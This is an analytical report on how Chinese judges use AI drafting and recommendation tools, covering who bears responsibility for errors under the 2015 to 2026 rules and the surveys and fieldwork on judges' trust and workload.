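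Based on this finding, a court could instead ask judges to write a short paragraph of their own reasons before they enter a result, and have the software generate the full text only afterwards. This would take a few minutes per case and preserve the part of the writing that was useful in the experiment.

### What the experiment with judges found

Liu and Li tested their argument in an experiment with real judges and describe the evidence as mixed. In the June 2026 interview, almost two years after the launch, Liu said the hypothesis still lacked sufficient proof and was more of a researcher's worry.

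Nobody has established that generated reasons make judges stick to wrong decisions, but a mixed result doesn't show that the drafts are harmless. The argument that they cause harm makes three claims, and each could be true without the next. Reading a supportive draft may make a judge more certain, that certainty may make the judge less willing to reconsider when new material turns up, and that reluctance may lead to more wrong rulings, though only if the first decision was wrong.

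The number of judges matters too. Researchers find them hard to recruit, and in a small study a serious effect could look doubtful. In an imaginary test with the charger file, half of the judges write their own reasons, half revise a generated draft, and all may change the ruling at the end. Suppose that 30 percent of those who write their own reasons notice the email and change the result, compared with 15 percent of those who revise a draft. With 100 judges in each group, chance would be unlikely to produce a gap this large. With 20 in each, the gap would be six judges against three, which chance could easily produce.

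A single session would also be too short to show effects that develop slowly. A judge who has written judgments for 15 years has a habit of checking for exceptions and will apply it to the first generated draft. The same judge may have lost some of that habit by the thousandth draft, and a new judge who has always worked with the model may never acquire it. Researchers would have to follow the same judges for several years to detect this.

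### Being convinced and being covered

The echo that worries Liu and Li differs from defensive use because, in their account, the judge sincerely finds the text convincing. The text restates the judge's own conclusion in better prose, with the articles of law attached. The judge takes this as confirmation, even though the text contains nothing that should change anyone's mind.

A defensive judge may find the same three pages padded and off the point, but keep them because they cite the right articles and an appeal court is unlikely to object. A third judge skims the first page and signs because a dozen judgments are due by Friday.

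An experimenter could distinguish the three kinds of judge by asking them how sure they are of their ruling before and after reading the draft, then showing them evidence against the ruling. The convinced judge would report more confidence after reading, while the defensive judge would report about the same as before. The judge who skimmed might be the easiest to persuade, having formed no attachment to the text.

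Judges might be more critical of a draft if they know a machine wrote it. HKU Law's *Prof. John Zhuang Liu* lists a 2026 article by Liu and Huijun Jia titled "AI Penalty in Judicial Reasoning: Indistinguishable from Human, Devalued When Revealed". The title suggests that people value judicial reasoning less once they learn that AI wrote it. If Shenzhen's judges share this tendency, it would work against the echo, because they always know where their drafts come from. Parties and appeal judges see only the finished judgment, so they would not have this reason to read it sceptically.

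### What judges say about the drafts

Most of what outsiders know about the views of Shenzhen's judges comes from Liu's conversations with them. Quite a few were reluctant to use the system at first because learning a new way of working takes effort. Most of those who tried it found that it saved time and began to use it often. This shows that they found it useful, but not necessarily that they trusted it.

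A senior judge who mainly handles complex company cases came closer to expressing trust, telling Liu that a person can write down all the facts of such a case and still overlook some details, "but AI does not forget". This is trust in the system's recall of a long file, which is narrower than trust in its legal judgment, and a judge can test that recall by looking up a detail. In the charger case, though, the risk is that the system retains the email but doesn't identify it as important.

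Judges disagree about which cases the system suits. Some, especially those who handle small-loan suits, have little interest in it because these cases need hardly any reasoning. Some also think it can do little in extremely complex cases, and one said it wasn't practical enough at either extreme. But judges with years of experience in company law told Liu they had already used the generated reasoning in many complex disputes.

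This differs from what researchers found in Shanghai. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of AI in three countries' courts, cites research showing that the 206 system was used mostly in simple, high-volume cases. The difference is probably because the tools do different things. A program that counts evidence and averages past sentences works best when cases are alike, but a judge who writes nearly identical judgments has little need for a program that writes arguments, because last week's can be reused.

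Inventing citations is the best-known fault of language models, but Liu says that this model hardly ever invents an article of law and that many judges who have used it report the same. Judgments rest mainly on statutes, so the model has less to look up than it would in a system built on precedent, and it works from a database of the actual texts.

Others are less sure about language models in general. Chen and Xu warn that these models can make up statutes, cases and facts, and can confuse a national law with a local rule or an old version with the current one. Sprick's *AI for China's Courts*, an essay from a July 2025 workshop, reports that models tested on a Chinese legal benchmark predicted sentences remarkably well, but did much worse when they had to cite specific articles or apply them accurately. Those models are now old, and we can infer little from their results about a model that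 can search a database of statutes. Such a search mostly keeps the model from citing articles that don't exist, but it doesn't ensure that the model picks the right article or quotes the part that weakens the judge's conclusion.

Judges also can't report errors they don't notice. They will notice an article number that doesn't exist, but nothing in the draft shows that an exception has been omitted. If judges report few errors, the drafts may contain few, or mainly ones that judges miss. A test file with a known answer, like the one with the engineer's email, would show which is true.

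Judges also have limited time to revise the drafts. At Shenzhen's 2025 load of 744 cases per judge, a judge who works 2,000 hours a year has about 2 hours and 40 minutes for each case, including the file, the hearing and the judgment. In 2024 the figure was about four hours. Revising a long draft properly could take up a good part of that time.

One court vice-president told Liu that AI might make strong judges stronger, because those who are good with it decide faster and the others fall behind. Courts appraise judges partly by the number of cases they close, so a judge who distrusts the drafts may feel obliged to use them anyway and edit them lightly.

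### What the court's figures count

The white paper's totals cover the system's work up to 31 August 2026, except for the number of filing applications, which it dates only as "since the launch".

| Task | Total |
|---|---|
| Filing applications checked | more than 1.3 million |
| Case files read | 609,000 |
| Hearings assisted | 269,000 |
| Documents drafted | 678,000 |
| Answers to requests for legal information | 22.7 million |

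The courts report that the system has been deeply involved in more than 700,000 cases in total. 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a short news item from the same week, gives the figure as more than 600,000. Several reports from earlier in the year do too, so the news item may have repeated an older count.

Shenzhen's courts closed 773,828 cases in 2025. At that pace they would have closed almost 1.7 million in the 26 months after the launch, and 700,000 would be a little over 40 percent of that. The share is probably higher among cases that need a reasoned judgment, because many closed cases concern enforcement. Still, a large number of cases apparently went through without much help from the model. Some judges may have distrusted it, and others may not have needed it, for example because they had 30 identical loan suits.

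The number of drafted documents is the closest measure of how much judges rely on the system, but it does not show how much of each draft they kept. The system records its own analysis and the points at which judges made decisions, so the court could compare each draft with the issued judgment and publish the result. Light editing would still be ambiguous, since it could mean that the draft was good or that the judge read it inattentively. A more informative figure would be how often judges changed the outcome after reading the reasons for it. If they almost never do, the revision step mainly improves the wording.

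The reported rise in cases per judge is a poor measure of what the software added. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the courts resolved 31 percent more civil and commercial cases from July to September 2024, while the average per judge rose 48.5 percent, from 33 a month to 49. If both figures refer to the same months a year earlier, the number of judges in the calculation must have fallen by about 12 percent (1.31 divided by 1.485 is 0.88).

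Zheng reports that Shenzhen's judges each handled 261 more cases in 2025 than the average for Guangdong province. The comparison would be more informative if it included the gap before the launch, because Shenzhen's judges may already have been busier.

The white paper also reports that the rate of appeals fell by 48 percent and that the rate at which higher courts changed rulings or sent them back fell by 65 percent. It attributes the improvements to new ways of managing trials, more specialized judges and better motivation, as well as to AI. If generated reasons contributed, they may have persuaded losing parties that an appeal was hopeless. That would be welcome if the rulings were right, but a well-written judgment against the trading company might also discourage it from appealing a case it should have won.

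None of these numbers measures trust, since a draft adds one document to the total whether or not the judge believed it.

### The national trial and the Faxin model

The system's functions are now part of the SPC's unified platform, and 23 intermediate and basic-level courts in 11 provinces were trying them out in September 2026, according to 百姓关注. The plan is to extend the trial and then introduce the functions nationwide. Liu expects this to be costly. Many courts in central and western China have lighter caseloads and less need for AI, and some have not fully moved to the electronic files that the model requires.

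The findings from Shenzhen may also be a poor guide to how judges in these courts will react to the software. In Shenzhen, 3,000 judges and assistants had used the system and commented on it, and the developers had revised it more than 500 times. Judges in other provinces receive a finished product that their own colleagues did not help to design. They may be as reluctant at first as the judges Liu saw in Shenzhen, and have fewer people around them who can vouch for the tool.

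The SPC introduced its own legal language model, Faxin, in November 2024. According to Sprick, the courts' publishing house manages the model, and a Tsinghua University laboratory and the company Modelbest developed it. Its training data come from the SPC's public website of rulings, its case database, a legal information service and the question-and-answer platform. Ferrari and colleagues report that the collection contains 320 million entries and 3.67 trillion characters. A judge can learn little about the model's accuracy from the amount of training data, and Sprick found no information on how the SPC had tested it.

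Faxin's marketing stresses official approval instead. Its publisher promises content that has passed the same security checks as legal publications and keeps to a correct political orientation. A judge may therefore feel that text from Faxin is safe to print because no superior is likely to object to it, without having any opinion on whether it is good law. Sprick suggests that judges may also find it comforting to have AI share the responsibility in sensitive cases. These are plausible guesses, but Sprick presents no interviews with judges to support them.

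Ferrari and colleagues, citing other scholarship, write that Faxin alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and that a record of this goes into the judge's performance review. If this is correct, Faxin combines drafting with the kind of deviation alert that other courts run separately, and judges would have the same reasons to follow its recommendations without believing them. Sprick's description of Faxin mentions no such alerts. The alerts would also make Faxin sharply different from Shenzhen's model, which drafts only after the judge has reached a conclusion and so has none of its own to compare with the judge's.

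Liu Guixiang, a senior judge at the Supreme People's Court (SPC), praised AI's efficiency but warned of bias, a lack of transparency and leaks of private information (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). In November 2026 the SPC was consulting on a draft opinion to regulate AI assistance in trials. At two meetings it heard from legislators, lawyers and scholars, including Zuo Weimin, who had recorded judges' complaints about similar-case search years earlier. One suggestion was to ask more front-line judges for their views.

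## Who answers for an error: the rules from 2015 to 2026

If the judge in the charger case overlooks the engineer's email and a higher court later overturns the ruling, the judge answers for the mistake, even if the software's summary made the email easy to miss. This follows from the judicial responsibility system, which holds judges responsible for the quality of the cases they decide, even years later. Those rules are older than most of the software. Since then, the SPC has mainly added the principle that responsibility stays with the judge however good the software becomes.

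### Which errors the 2015 rules punish

The Supreme People's Court issued its opinion on judicial responsibility in September 2015, at first only for courts piloting the reforms. The reforms spread nationwide after a conference in July 2016, according to China Daily's *Key changes to China's judicial system since 2012* (2017). In December 2018 the Supreme People's Court was still telling courts to put them fully into effect, because some places had not done so.

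Judges bear lifelong responsibility for their rulings, but they can be formally punished only if they broke the law on purpose, or if their gross negligence led to a wrong ruling with serious consequences.

Some of the faults the opinion lists, such as taking bribes or forging evidence, have little to do with software, but others could easily involve it. A poor software-generated summary could lead a judge to leave key evidence out of a report to the adjudication committee, and a poor draft could cause an error in the operative part of a judgment, which sets out what the parties must do. The judge is at fault in either case if the mistake was gross negligence and led to a wrong ruling with serious consequences.

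The opinion also protects judges. When a court reopens a final case and changes the result, the original judge does not answer for a wrong decision if the change came from new evidence. The same applies if the judge can reasonably explain a different reading of the law, or a different view of disputed facts under the rules of evidence. The judge who gave the carer 44 months for theft and wrote down the reasons is therefore in little danger of formal punishment, even if a later court prefers 30.

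The judge in the charger case has a weaker defence, because the email was in the file all along. It is hard to say whether missing one email among 40 is gross negligence, since the opinion defines neither that term nor "serious consequences". Zhou Changjun (2016), a law professor at Shandong University, complained in *司法责任制改革中的法官问责* that the standards for holding judges to account were unclear, and called for a separate law on disciplining them.

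Fan's article on trial management describes two kinds of liability lighter than formal punishment. Judges answer for quality defects, such as a wrongly cited article of law or a procedural slip that did not affect the result. They also answer for their appraisal figures, and those with bad figures can lose a bonus, years of seniority or their post as a judge. Neither kind of liability requires gross negligence. Most software errors that anyone notices, such as a generated paragraph that quotes an old version of a statute, would probably count as quality defects.

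Ding Lianghua (2024), in *法官责任的层次及展开*, likewise argues that judges remain answerable for lesser breaches that fall outside the disciplinary procedure. But Ding also observes that courts carried out the parts of the reform that gave judges power more thoroughly than those that held them responsible. In 2021 the Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission held a meeting specifically to press for accountability. The threat of being held responsible may have been weaker in practice than the rules suggested, at least until then.

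### Who can share the blame

A judge who sits alone bears full responsibility for the facts and the law, while the members of a panel share it. If the adjudication committee overrules the panel and gets the case wrong, the committee members in the majority are responsible for the error and the panel is not. If the committee upholds the panel's mistake, both are responsible. Assistants are responsible for their own work, as is any judge who had a duty to check it.

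This scheme assigns no responsibility to software. If a judge's assistant summarizes the charger file and leaves out the email, both the assistant and the judge may have to answer for the omission. If a program leaves it out, only the judge can be held responsible.

The company that built the program does not answer for errors in the assistant's place. Zheng Xi (2025), a law professor in Beijing, argues in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* that technology companies, which develop and maintain the systems, have in substance also become participants in adjudication. Zheng wants courts to limit and supervise that role. A court might have a contract claim against a supplier, but this would not help the judge at an appraisal.

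Judges can more realistically expect to share responsibility for an error with court leaders. The reforms took away leaders' power to sign off most judgments, but the review of drafts that the SPC has promoted since 2023 partly restores it. In the cases covered, the court cannot print the judgment until a leader has read and approved the draft. Fan reports that in one city's court, division heads review a random sample of at least 10 percent of ordinary cases, vice-presidents review sensitive and difficult ones, and the president reviews those of national or citywide importance.

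A leader's approval does not relieve the judge of responsibility. Under the 2015 opinion, leaders answer for a wrong ruling only if they neglected or misused their supervision, deliberately or through gross negligence, and serious consequences followed. If the judge cuts the carer's sentence to 30 months after a remark from the division head, the judge still signs the judgment and answers for it. A judge who disagrees is safer letting the case go to the committee, because if the committee imposes 30 months, it takes over the responsibility.

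Fan suspects that some panels refer cases to the committee for this reason, though this is an inference about their motives. Other research that Fan cites describes judges doing the opposite before the 2023 review began. Some avoided asking leaders to supervise sensitive cases because the extra step would slow them down and hurt their closing rates.

The reviewing leader may not care much about the software either. A head of trial management told Fan that younger judges lack a sense of a case's political and social effects, and that the review mainly serves to teach them this. Telling such a reviewer that the sentence matches the program's average gains a judge little.

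### What the AI rules add

The Supreme People's Court's opinion of December 2022 bars AI from deciding cases and makes whoever decides a case responsible for the decision. It also gives every user the right to choose whether to use AI's help and to stop using it at any time.

The opinion allows the output to serve only as a reference, whether in trying cases or in supervising and managing trials, so the limit also applies to deviation alerts. A division head who treats an alert as proof that the 44-month sentence is wrong goes beyond what the opinion allows, as does a judge who adopts the software's figure without thinking.

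In March 2026, Zhang Jun told the national legislature that only judges can bear responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). His statement restates the 2022 rule with more authority, but leaves open what counts as careful use of the software.

In November 2026 the Supreme People's Court was drafting an opinion on AI-assisted trials, which it did not appear to have issued by early December. According to the court, participants in the consultation meetings agreed that courts must enforce both the judge's responsibility for the trial and the leaders' responsibility for supervising it. They also agreed that courts must not sacrifice quality for efficiency or rush to be the first to adopt the tools.

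Officials from central government and Party bodies suggested changes to the opinion that would affect who gets blamed for an error. One wanted a separate chapter on prohibited uses, so that a judge could check a list instead of guessing what an inspector might later call negligent. Another wanted the opinion to distinguish generative AI from older data-analysis tools. This would make sense, because a judge can catch errors more easily in a generated paragraph than in a predicted criminal sentence.

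The advice to consult more front-line judges is also relevant to responsibility, because the judges who will have to answer for the software's mistakes could best explain which mistakes they would have time to catch.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on lawsuits involving AI. Its 24 articles cover matters such as false output, self-driving cars and copyright, and guide judges in deciding who pays when AI harms somebody. The opinion is separate from the similarly named draft on the courts' own use of AI.

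### Whether judges fear being blamed for the software

There is very little direct evidence that judges worry about answering for a program they cannot inspect, though it seems natural that they would. Liu's visits to judges in Shenzhen were probably the best opportunity to hear about this worry, but in the interview with 第一财经 Liu reported no judge who feared punishment for the system's errors. The judges may not have feared it, or may not have wanted to raise it with a visiting researcher.

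The same article reports a concern inside the courts that drafting tools could influence the decision itself, which is a worry about independence rather than blame. The article also cites a survey in which fewer than a fifth of Chinese internet users were willing to trust large language models in the justice system, but the survey polled the public rather than judges.

Fan's interviews, conducted between October 2023 and July 2024, concern appraisal in general, and the published quotations do not discuss AI errors. Fan spoke to court presidents, division heads and heads of trial management, not to ordinary judges. One manager admitted that judges already work towards the appraisal figures to improve their ranking. Another thought the incentives were weak, because a good judge earned about 1,000 yuan a year more than a poor one and judges took turns receiving honours. If that is typical, judges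 who protect themselves are thinking less of money than of their standing with superiors, or of the small risk of much more serious consequences.

The rest is either inference, such as Sprick's suggestion that judges may like to share responsibility with AI, or evidence that is not about software, such as the Jiangxi judges' reluctance to object to a higher court.

No published case is known in which a Chinese court disciplined a judge over an AI error. Such cases may still exist, since a court could handle the matter internally and record it as careless drafting. Judges have faced criminal cases over disputed rulings that had nothing to do with AI. Fan cites examples from Guangdong and Henan, with court decisions dated 2004 and 2012.

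In July 2026 the news outlet 极目新闻 reported that a district court in Yichang, Hubei province, had admonished a lawyer whose supporting cases were mostly false. One case number did not exist, another belonged to an unrelated judgment, and the text of a judicial interpretation had been altered. The lawyer explained that an assistant had collected the material with AI and that nobody had fully checked it. The court held that using AI was no excuse. The ruling does not bind any disciplinary body, but a judge who had signed a similar document would find it awkward to argue that using AI excused the errors.

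### When following the software is the safer choice

A judge can have good reason to follow a tool that is probably wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the judge and the software disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is the software. An error either way does the judge 10 units of harm, a measure that combines embarrassment, lost appraisal points and the risk of punishment. The expected harm is then 7 units from following the software (0.7 × 10) and 3 from overriding it (0.3 × 10), so in this case the judge overrides it.

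Now suppose a judge who overrides the software must also write a justification and talk to the division head, which together add a burden of 5. Or suppose superiors blame a judge less for an error the software also made, so that the error carries a burden of only 4.

| Situation | Cost of following | Cost of overriding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no justification needed | 7 | 3 | Override |
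| Overriding needs a justification | 7 | 3 + 5 = 8 | Follow |
| Following reduces the blame | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 3 | Follow |
| Both | 2.8 | 8 | Follow |

In the second row, the judge complies to avoid trouble but gets no protection from doing so. In the third row, nobody pressures the judge, who is drawn to the software because it offers protection against blame. This use is defensive, like writing a search report to support a decision already made, except that it also changes the ruling.

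In the third row, following the software is only slightly better for the judge. If the judge thought the software had a 28 percent chance of being right, overriding it would again be slightly better. When both effects apply, the judge's opinion of the software no longer affects the choice. Even a judge who is certain that the software is wrong faces a loss of 4 for following it and 5 for overriding it. A more accurate program would reduce the harm done by following it, but it could not make this judge more willing to follow, because the judge already follows every time.

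The table counts only the consequences for the judge, but most judges presumably also mind sending someone to prison for too long. If that concern adds more than 2.5 to the official penalty for an error, the judge in the second row overrides the software instead of following it. In the last row, it would have to add more than 13, which is more than the official penalty itself.

The model also assumes that every error is discovered. If appeals and inspections find only one in five, the average penalty for an error falls from 10 to 2. In the second row, the expected burden is then 1.4 for following the recommendation and 5.6 for overriding it, because the judge has to write a justification for every override. This may be the weak point of lifelong responsibility, since a severe but rare penalty influences a busy judge less than a form that has to be filled in every time.

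### Cover in law and cover in practice

The rules give judges no right to the reduction from 10 to 4. The 2015 opinion does not list reliance on software as a reason to excuse an error, and the 2022 opinion places responsibility on whoever decides the case. A program's proposal of 30 months is not a legal reason for a sentence, and a judge who can give good reasons is already protected without the software.

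But the gross negligence standard may still give some protection to judges who follow the software. A disciplinary body has to decide how careless the judge was, and the software's record is likely to influence that decision. A judge who followed a court-approved tool can argue that doing so showed at least ordinary care, while a judge who dismissed a correct warning has left evidence of being warned. The second error looks worse in the file, even if both did the same harm. No published decision confirms that disciplinary bodies reason this way, though people who judge mistakes in hindsight often do.

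Following a recommendation is more likely to protect a judge from the lighter forms of liability, where a superior or an inspector decides whether something was a defect. Fan describes a platform in one city's courts that links similar cases to guides on how to handle them, and uses those guides as the standard for identifying wrongly decided cases. A judge who follows a guide is therefore following the standard by which the court will later assess the ruling. The example comes from a 2021 book, so it predates the rule that AI output is only a reference, and the guides may not be AI output at all. It is still the clearest sign that a court can build this kind of protection into its software without describing it as protection.

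Where the appraisal only counts results, a reversal by a higher court lowers the judge's figures by the same amount whether the judge followed the software or overrode it. Following the software therefore helps the judge only if it accurately predicts what the higher court will accept.

The tool must also be official to protect a judge from blame. Liu says that many judges in China and abroad already use commercial models such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT privately. A judge who adopted a mistake from one of these would be unlikely to mention it to an inspector, since that would reveal the use of an unapproved tool on top of the error. Such judges probably use the output because they find it helpful.

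Researchers could measure the reduction in blame without asking judges about their fears. They could show court leaders and disciplinary committee members the same wrong ruling, telling half that the judge had followed the software and half that the judge had overridden it. If the first group recommended milder consequences, following the software would protect judges in practice, whatever the official opinions provide. If both groups were equally strict, judges who follow the software for protection would be overestimating that protection.

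### Whether a judge can really decline

The 2022 opinion gives users of AI the right to decline it, but it is not always clear who the user is. A judge who asks for a draft is clearly a user, but the opinion also promotes deviation alerts under the heading of court management, where the user is arguably the leader who receives the warning. On that reading, the judge may refuse to look at a proposed sentence but cannot stop the system from comparing the draft with it.

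The opinion also directs courts to publicize the technology, train staff and encourage them to take part fully. It contains no procedure for a judge whose superior objects to a refusal, and it does not forbid courts from counting use of the software in appraisals. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice finds that training in these tools is neither mandatory nor systematic, so some judges may be expected to use a system without proper training.

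In the model, a judge who can freely decline to use the software never sees its answer, writes no justification and bears only the consequences of any mistakes. If the division head holds a refusal against the judge, and this adds a penalty of 5, declining becomes as bad for the judge as overriding, so the judge still has the right to decline but would be unwise to use it.

Once a court bases its targets on what judges achieve with the software, judges who work without it fall behind, even if nobody has ordered them to use it and their division head sincerely regards it as optional.

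A right to decline to use the software would be more useful if courts withheld records of each judge's use from the people who appraise judges, and adjusted expected caseloads for those who work without it. The first measure would require few resources, but the second would use up some of the time the software was meant to save.

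## Surveys and court fieldwork on when judges use the tools

No published survey in China seems to have asked a large number of judges whether they would decline the software if given a free choice, or asked any judges whether they believe what it shows them. Courts may have surveyed their own judges without publishing the results. The published evidence that covers several tools consists of surveys of other groups, surveys of judges on other subjects, and two field studies of workload and efficiency.

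### Surveys that come close

Chinese judges answer questionnaires about their work. Hu Changming, a judge at Beijing's high court, ran a survey on job satisfaction between 30 March and 10 April 2015 and analysed 2,660 responses, according to China Justice Observer. Zhang Nan, Cao Peiling and colleagues (2024), in *法官工作时间贫困感的前因及其司法决策后果的质性探究*, a study of judges who run short of time, cite a 2020 survey in which 82 percent of judges and 73 percent of judges' assistants called their workload heavy or unbearable. These answers reflect poorly on the courts, but complaining about overwork is safer than complaining about a program that the court president has praised.

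The surveys on AI covered people other than judges. LexisNexis, which sells legal research and AI tools, surveyed 404 legal professionals in mainland China. Caixin Global's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025) reports that 88 percent of them already used AI at work, 20 percentage points more than a year earlier. The figure was 93 percent for lawyers and trainees, and 86 percent for company counsel, compliance officers and risk managers. The report gives no figure for judges, whose superiors choose most of their software. In Judicature, Li and Chen discuss their survey of about 1,000 Chinese internet users and their interviews with more than 100 people seeking legal aid. Their results concern what the public and litigants think of court technology.

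Zhang and Xu (2025) conclude in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* that judges see the consistency of language models as a threat to their independence and are reluctant to accept them, but their figures are for American and British judges. For China, they cite Shenzhen's adoption of its system, which shows what court leaders wanted but not what judges thought. They also give inconsistent figures for the share of American judges who are unsure about AI, with 68 percent in one passage and 58 percent in another.

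A recent American survey shows what a Chinese one might look like. Researchers at Northwestern University drew a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Because the other 390 judges did not reply, the true share in the sample could in theory be anywhere from 14 to 91 percent. The extremes are unlikely, but judges who are curious about AI were probably more willing to reply. The figure also measures use rather than trust.

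In China, the results of a survey on judges' trust would depend heavily on who conducted it. Suppose 40 percent of judges trust their court's software. If their own court sends the questionnaire, and half of the other judges therefore claim to trust the software, the survey will show 70 percent trust.

Researchers can estimate how many judges have followed the software when they thought it was wrong, without learning which ones. They give half of the judges, chosen at random, four harmless statements about work and ask only how many are true. The other half get the same four plus "I have followed the software when I thought it was wrong". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40 percent of judges have done so. The method needs many respondents. If judges' counts have a standard deviation of about one statement, 400 judges would give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and a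 survey as large as Hu's would reduce it to about 8.

### Whether judges have time to check an output

Between April 2021 and August 2022, Zhang Nan and colleagues interviewed 51 judges and judges' assistants in north, central and south-east China. Thirty-three worked in basic-level courts, 17 in intermediate courts and one in a high court. Twenty-two handled enforcement (collecting what a judgment has awarded), 19 civil trials and 10 criminal trials. The interviews lasted one to three hours each and were about feeling short of time.

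The interview questions that the article reproduces do not mention AI, and the interviews took place before Shenzhen had its language model. The interviews are useful here because a judge can catch a program's mistake only by spending time on the case file.

Many judges were short of time. One enforcement judge said criminal judgments could run to 50 or 60 pages and there was time to read only a small part. A civil judge compared hurried work on a complicated case to pruning a tree down to its bare branches. The judge made sure the general direction was right and skipped repeated checks of the evidence. Another sometimes had to rule by the deadline without feeling certain. Zhang Nan and colleagues conclude that judges who are short of time lower the degree of certainty they require before deciding.

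Suppose a case file contains 40 documents and the software's summary gives little weight to the one that matters. A judge who has time to open only ten of them, chosen at random, has a one in four chance of finding it. The judge will find it by opening all 40, but then the summary saves no time.

Being rushed may also affect which outputs a judge accepts. Zhang Nan and colleagues cite psychological research in which people under time pressure looked harder for evidence that agreed with their first view and neglected other evidence. That research was about decisions in general, but if it applies to judges, a busy judge will tend to accept outputs that match a first impression and question only those that don't.

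The interview most relevant to trust is about human assistants. A criminal judge said that in some simple cases assistants did the real work while the judge went through the formalities, and that the judge then could not be sure whether anything was wrong. A judge who relies on an assistant's work without trusting it could presumably sign a generated draft the same way. But a summary that links each fact to a page might be easier to check than an assistant's account, and might leave the judge better informed.

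Some judges coped by handling certain cases carefully and letting the quality of others slip, such as those that attracted little attention. A mistake in a summary or draft would be most likely to go uncorrected in these neglected cases, whether or not they were legally simple.

When the interviewees mentioned software, they mostly described it as a burden. Their courts were moving to paperless work, and judges complained of confusing platforms and unclear procedures. One civil judge had to upload every file, send documents to the parties by computer and click through one task after another. For these judges, court technology in 2021 and 2022 largely meant extra clerical work, which may have made some of them wary of later tools.

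Zhang Nan and colleagues chose interviewees who had recently handled cases and told them the theme of the interviews, which encouraged complaints about lack of time. The interviews therefore show how lack of time affects judges' reading, but not what share of judges skim their files.

### Which departments gained in one county court

*红利差异与组织失序* by Zhang Qichen (2025) examines a single court in much more depth. The court serves a county of more than a million people in north China, which Zhang gives the pseudonym An County. Zhang did fieldwork there from August 2022 to September 2023 and returned in January 2024 and April 2025, observing and interviewing judges in the filing, civil, criminal and enforcement divisions. The court began installing its smart court systems in 2016, and by 2019 they had largely settled into their present form.

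The study's figures show how long each stage of a civil case took on average.

| Stage | 2019 (days) | 2024 (days) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | 3.41 | 1.16 | −66% |
| Trial | 78.50 | 40.37 | −49% |
| Enforcement | 115.25 | 113.54 | −1% |

Zhang Qichen attributes the difference to the type of work. Staff can complete a filing entirely on a computer, and the software took over much of the registering, screening and assigning of cases. Trials also largely moved online. But enforcement often requires someone to leave the building. The system can block the transfer of a debtor's car, but an official still has to find the car before the court can sell it. A deputy head of the enforcement centre complained that online tasks and paperwork took up so much time that staff could go out only occasionally and briefly.

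This explanation makes sense, but the comparison depends on the year. In 2023 enforcement took an average of 66 days, 43 percent less than in 2019, before the average jumped again. The study also lacks a comparison with a similar court that did not use the software, and the judges were under heavy pressure to close cases throughout. The figures are good evidence that filing and trials became faster, but much weaker evidence of how much the software contributed. They also cover whole systems, so they do not show what judges thought of any particular recommendation.

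The fieldwork helps explain why judges might find a tool unhelpful even when it works as intended. Higher courts chose the technology, and the divisions that handle cases had little say. In Zhang Qichen's account, the systems mainly served supervisors, who could now follow every stage of a case and rank courts by their closing times. Criminal judges had another reason for caution, because criminal files and procedures are subject to stricter rules than civil ones, which makes AI harder to introduce.

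Officials in the enforcement division also act on a computer's answer without having to believe it. The SPC has a system that searches records across the country for a debtor's assets. If it finds nothing, and the creditor can't suggest where else to look, the court may suspend the case and count it as closed. Zhang Qichen found that a thorough investigation could have resolved some of these cases. Officials suspended them because difficult cases would have raised the division's average closing time, and an empty search result made the suspension legitimate.

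Creditors noticed, and many filed petitions (formal complaints to the authorities). In some cases, the officials then quickly found assets the debtor had hidden. Enforcement petitions rose from about 4 per thousand cases in 2018 to 61 per thousand in 2024. Of the 264 filed in 2024, 145 were requests for the court to resume a case.

An asset search retrieves database records and doesn't predict or recommend anything, so the example applies only partly to similar-case lists or sentencing recommendations. But the officials used the search result to justify a step that suited them for other reasons, much as a judge might use a convenient list of precedents.

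### Tasks, difficult cases and seniority

No published study reports the same Chinese judges' answers about several tools. Comparisons between tasks, cases or judges must therefore combine evidence from different courts and years, and most of these comparisons are weak.

| Comparison | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Court software speeds up filing and trials more than enforcement | Supported in one county | Closing times and fieldwork, 2019–2024 |
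| Judges trust transcripts and file summaries more than generated reasons | Suggested | Ease of checking, and remarks by a few judges |
| Judges trust similar-case lists more than proposed sentences | Untested | No study covers both with the same judges |
| Judges use older criminal software more in simple cases | Suggested | Research on Shanghai's 206 system |
| Judges use language models more in difficult cases | Suggested | Conversations in Shenzhen, where judges disagreed |
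| Junior judges rely on software more than senior ones | Untested | No study compares them |

Transcription is probably the least risky task for judges, since they attended the hearing and can play back the recording. Nobody seems to have asked them how far they trust the transcript. Caixin Global put file review first in its March 2026 list of the main uses of AI in Chinese courts. A file summary is harder to check than a transcript because the judge may not know what is missing from it. The Shenzhen judge who praised the software for not forgetting details trusted it with file review, but that is one person's view.

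The best evidence is on case-search tools, and it is mixed. Judges complained about irrelevant cases but readily looked for better ones elsewhere. The fieldwork on anchoring to proposed sentences covers prosecutors rather than judges, so the table lists that comparison as untested.

Judges speak well of generated reasons in official media. CGTN (2025), China's international state broadcaster, features a judge, Zhao, who generated more than 70 percent of a draft judgment with one click. Zhao found the reasoning and the outcome highly satisfactory, although the language still needed work. Zhao's endorsement is more sweeping than what Liu heard from most judges in Shenzhen, where Liu and Li found that judges enter the outcome themselves. But a broadcaster chooses whom to feature, and a judge has little reason to criticize the court's software on camera. The 70 percent also measures how much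 of the draft the program wrote, not how much of that text Zhao kept.

Figures on time saved don't fill the gap either. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that AI in Hainan cut drafting time by 90 percent for procedural documents and 70 percent for written judgments. This difference doesn't show that judges accept routine text more readily. If a notice used to take ten minutes and a judgment five hours, AI would save nine minutes on the notice and three and a half hours on the judgment, so a judge might value the judgment tool far more. Time savings also depend on how much judges check the output, and are greatest when they don't check it at all.

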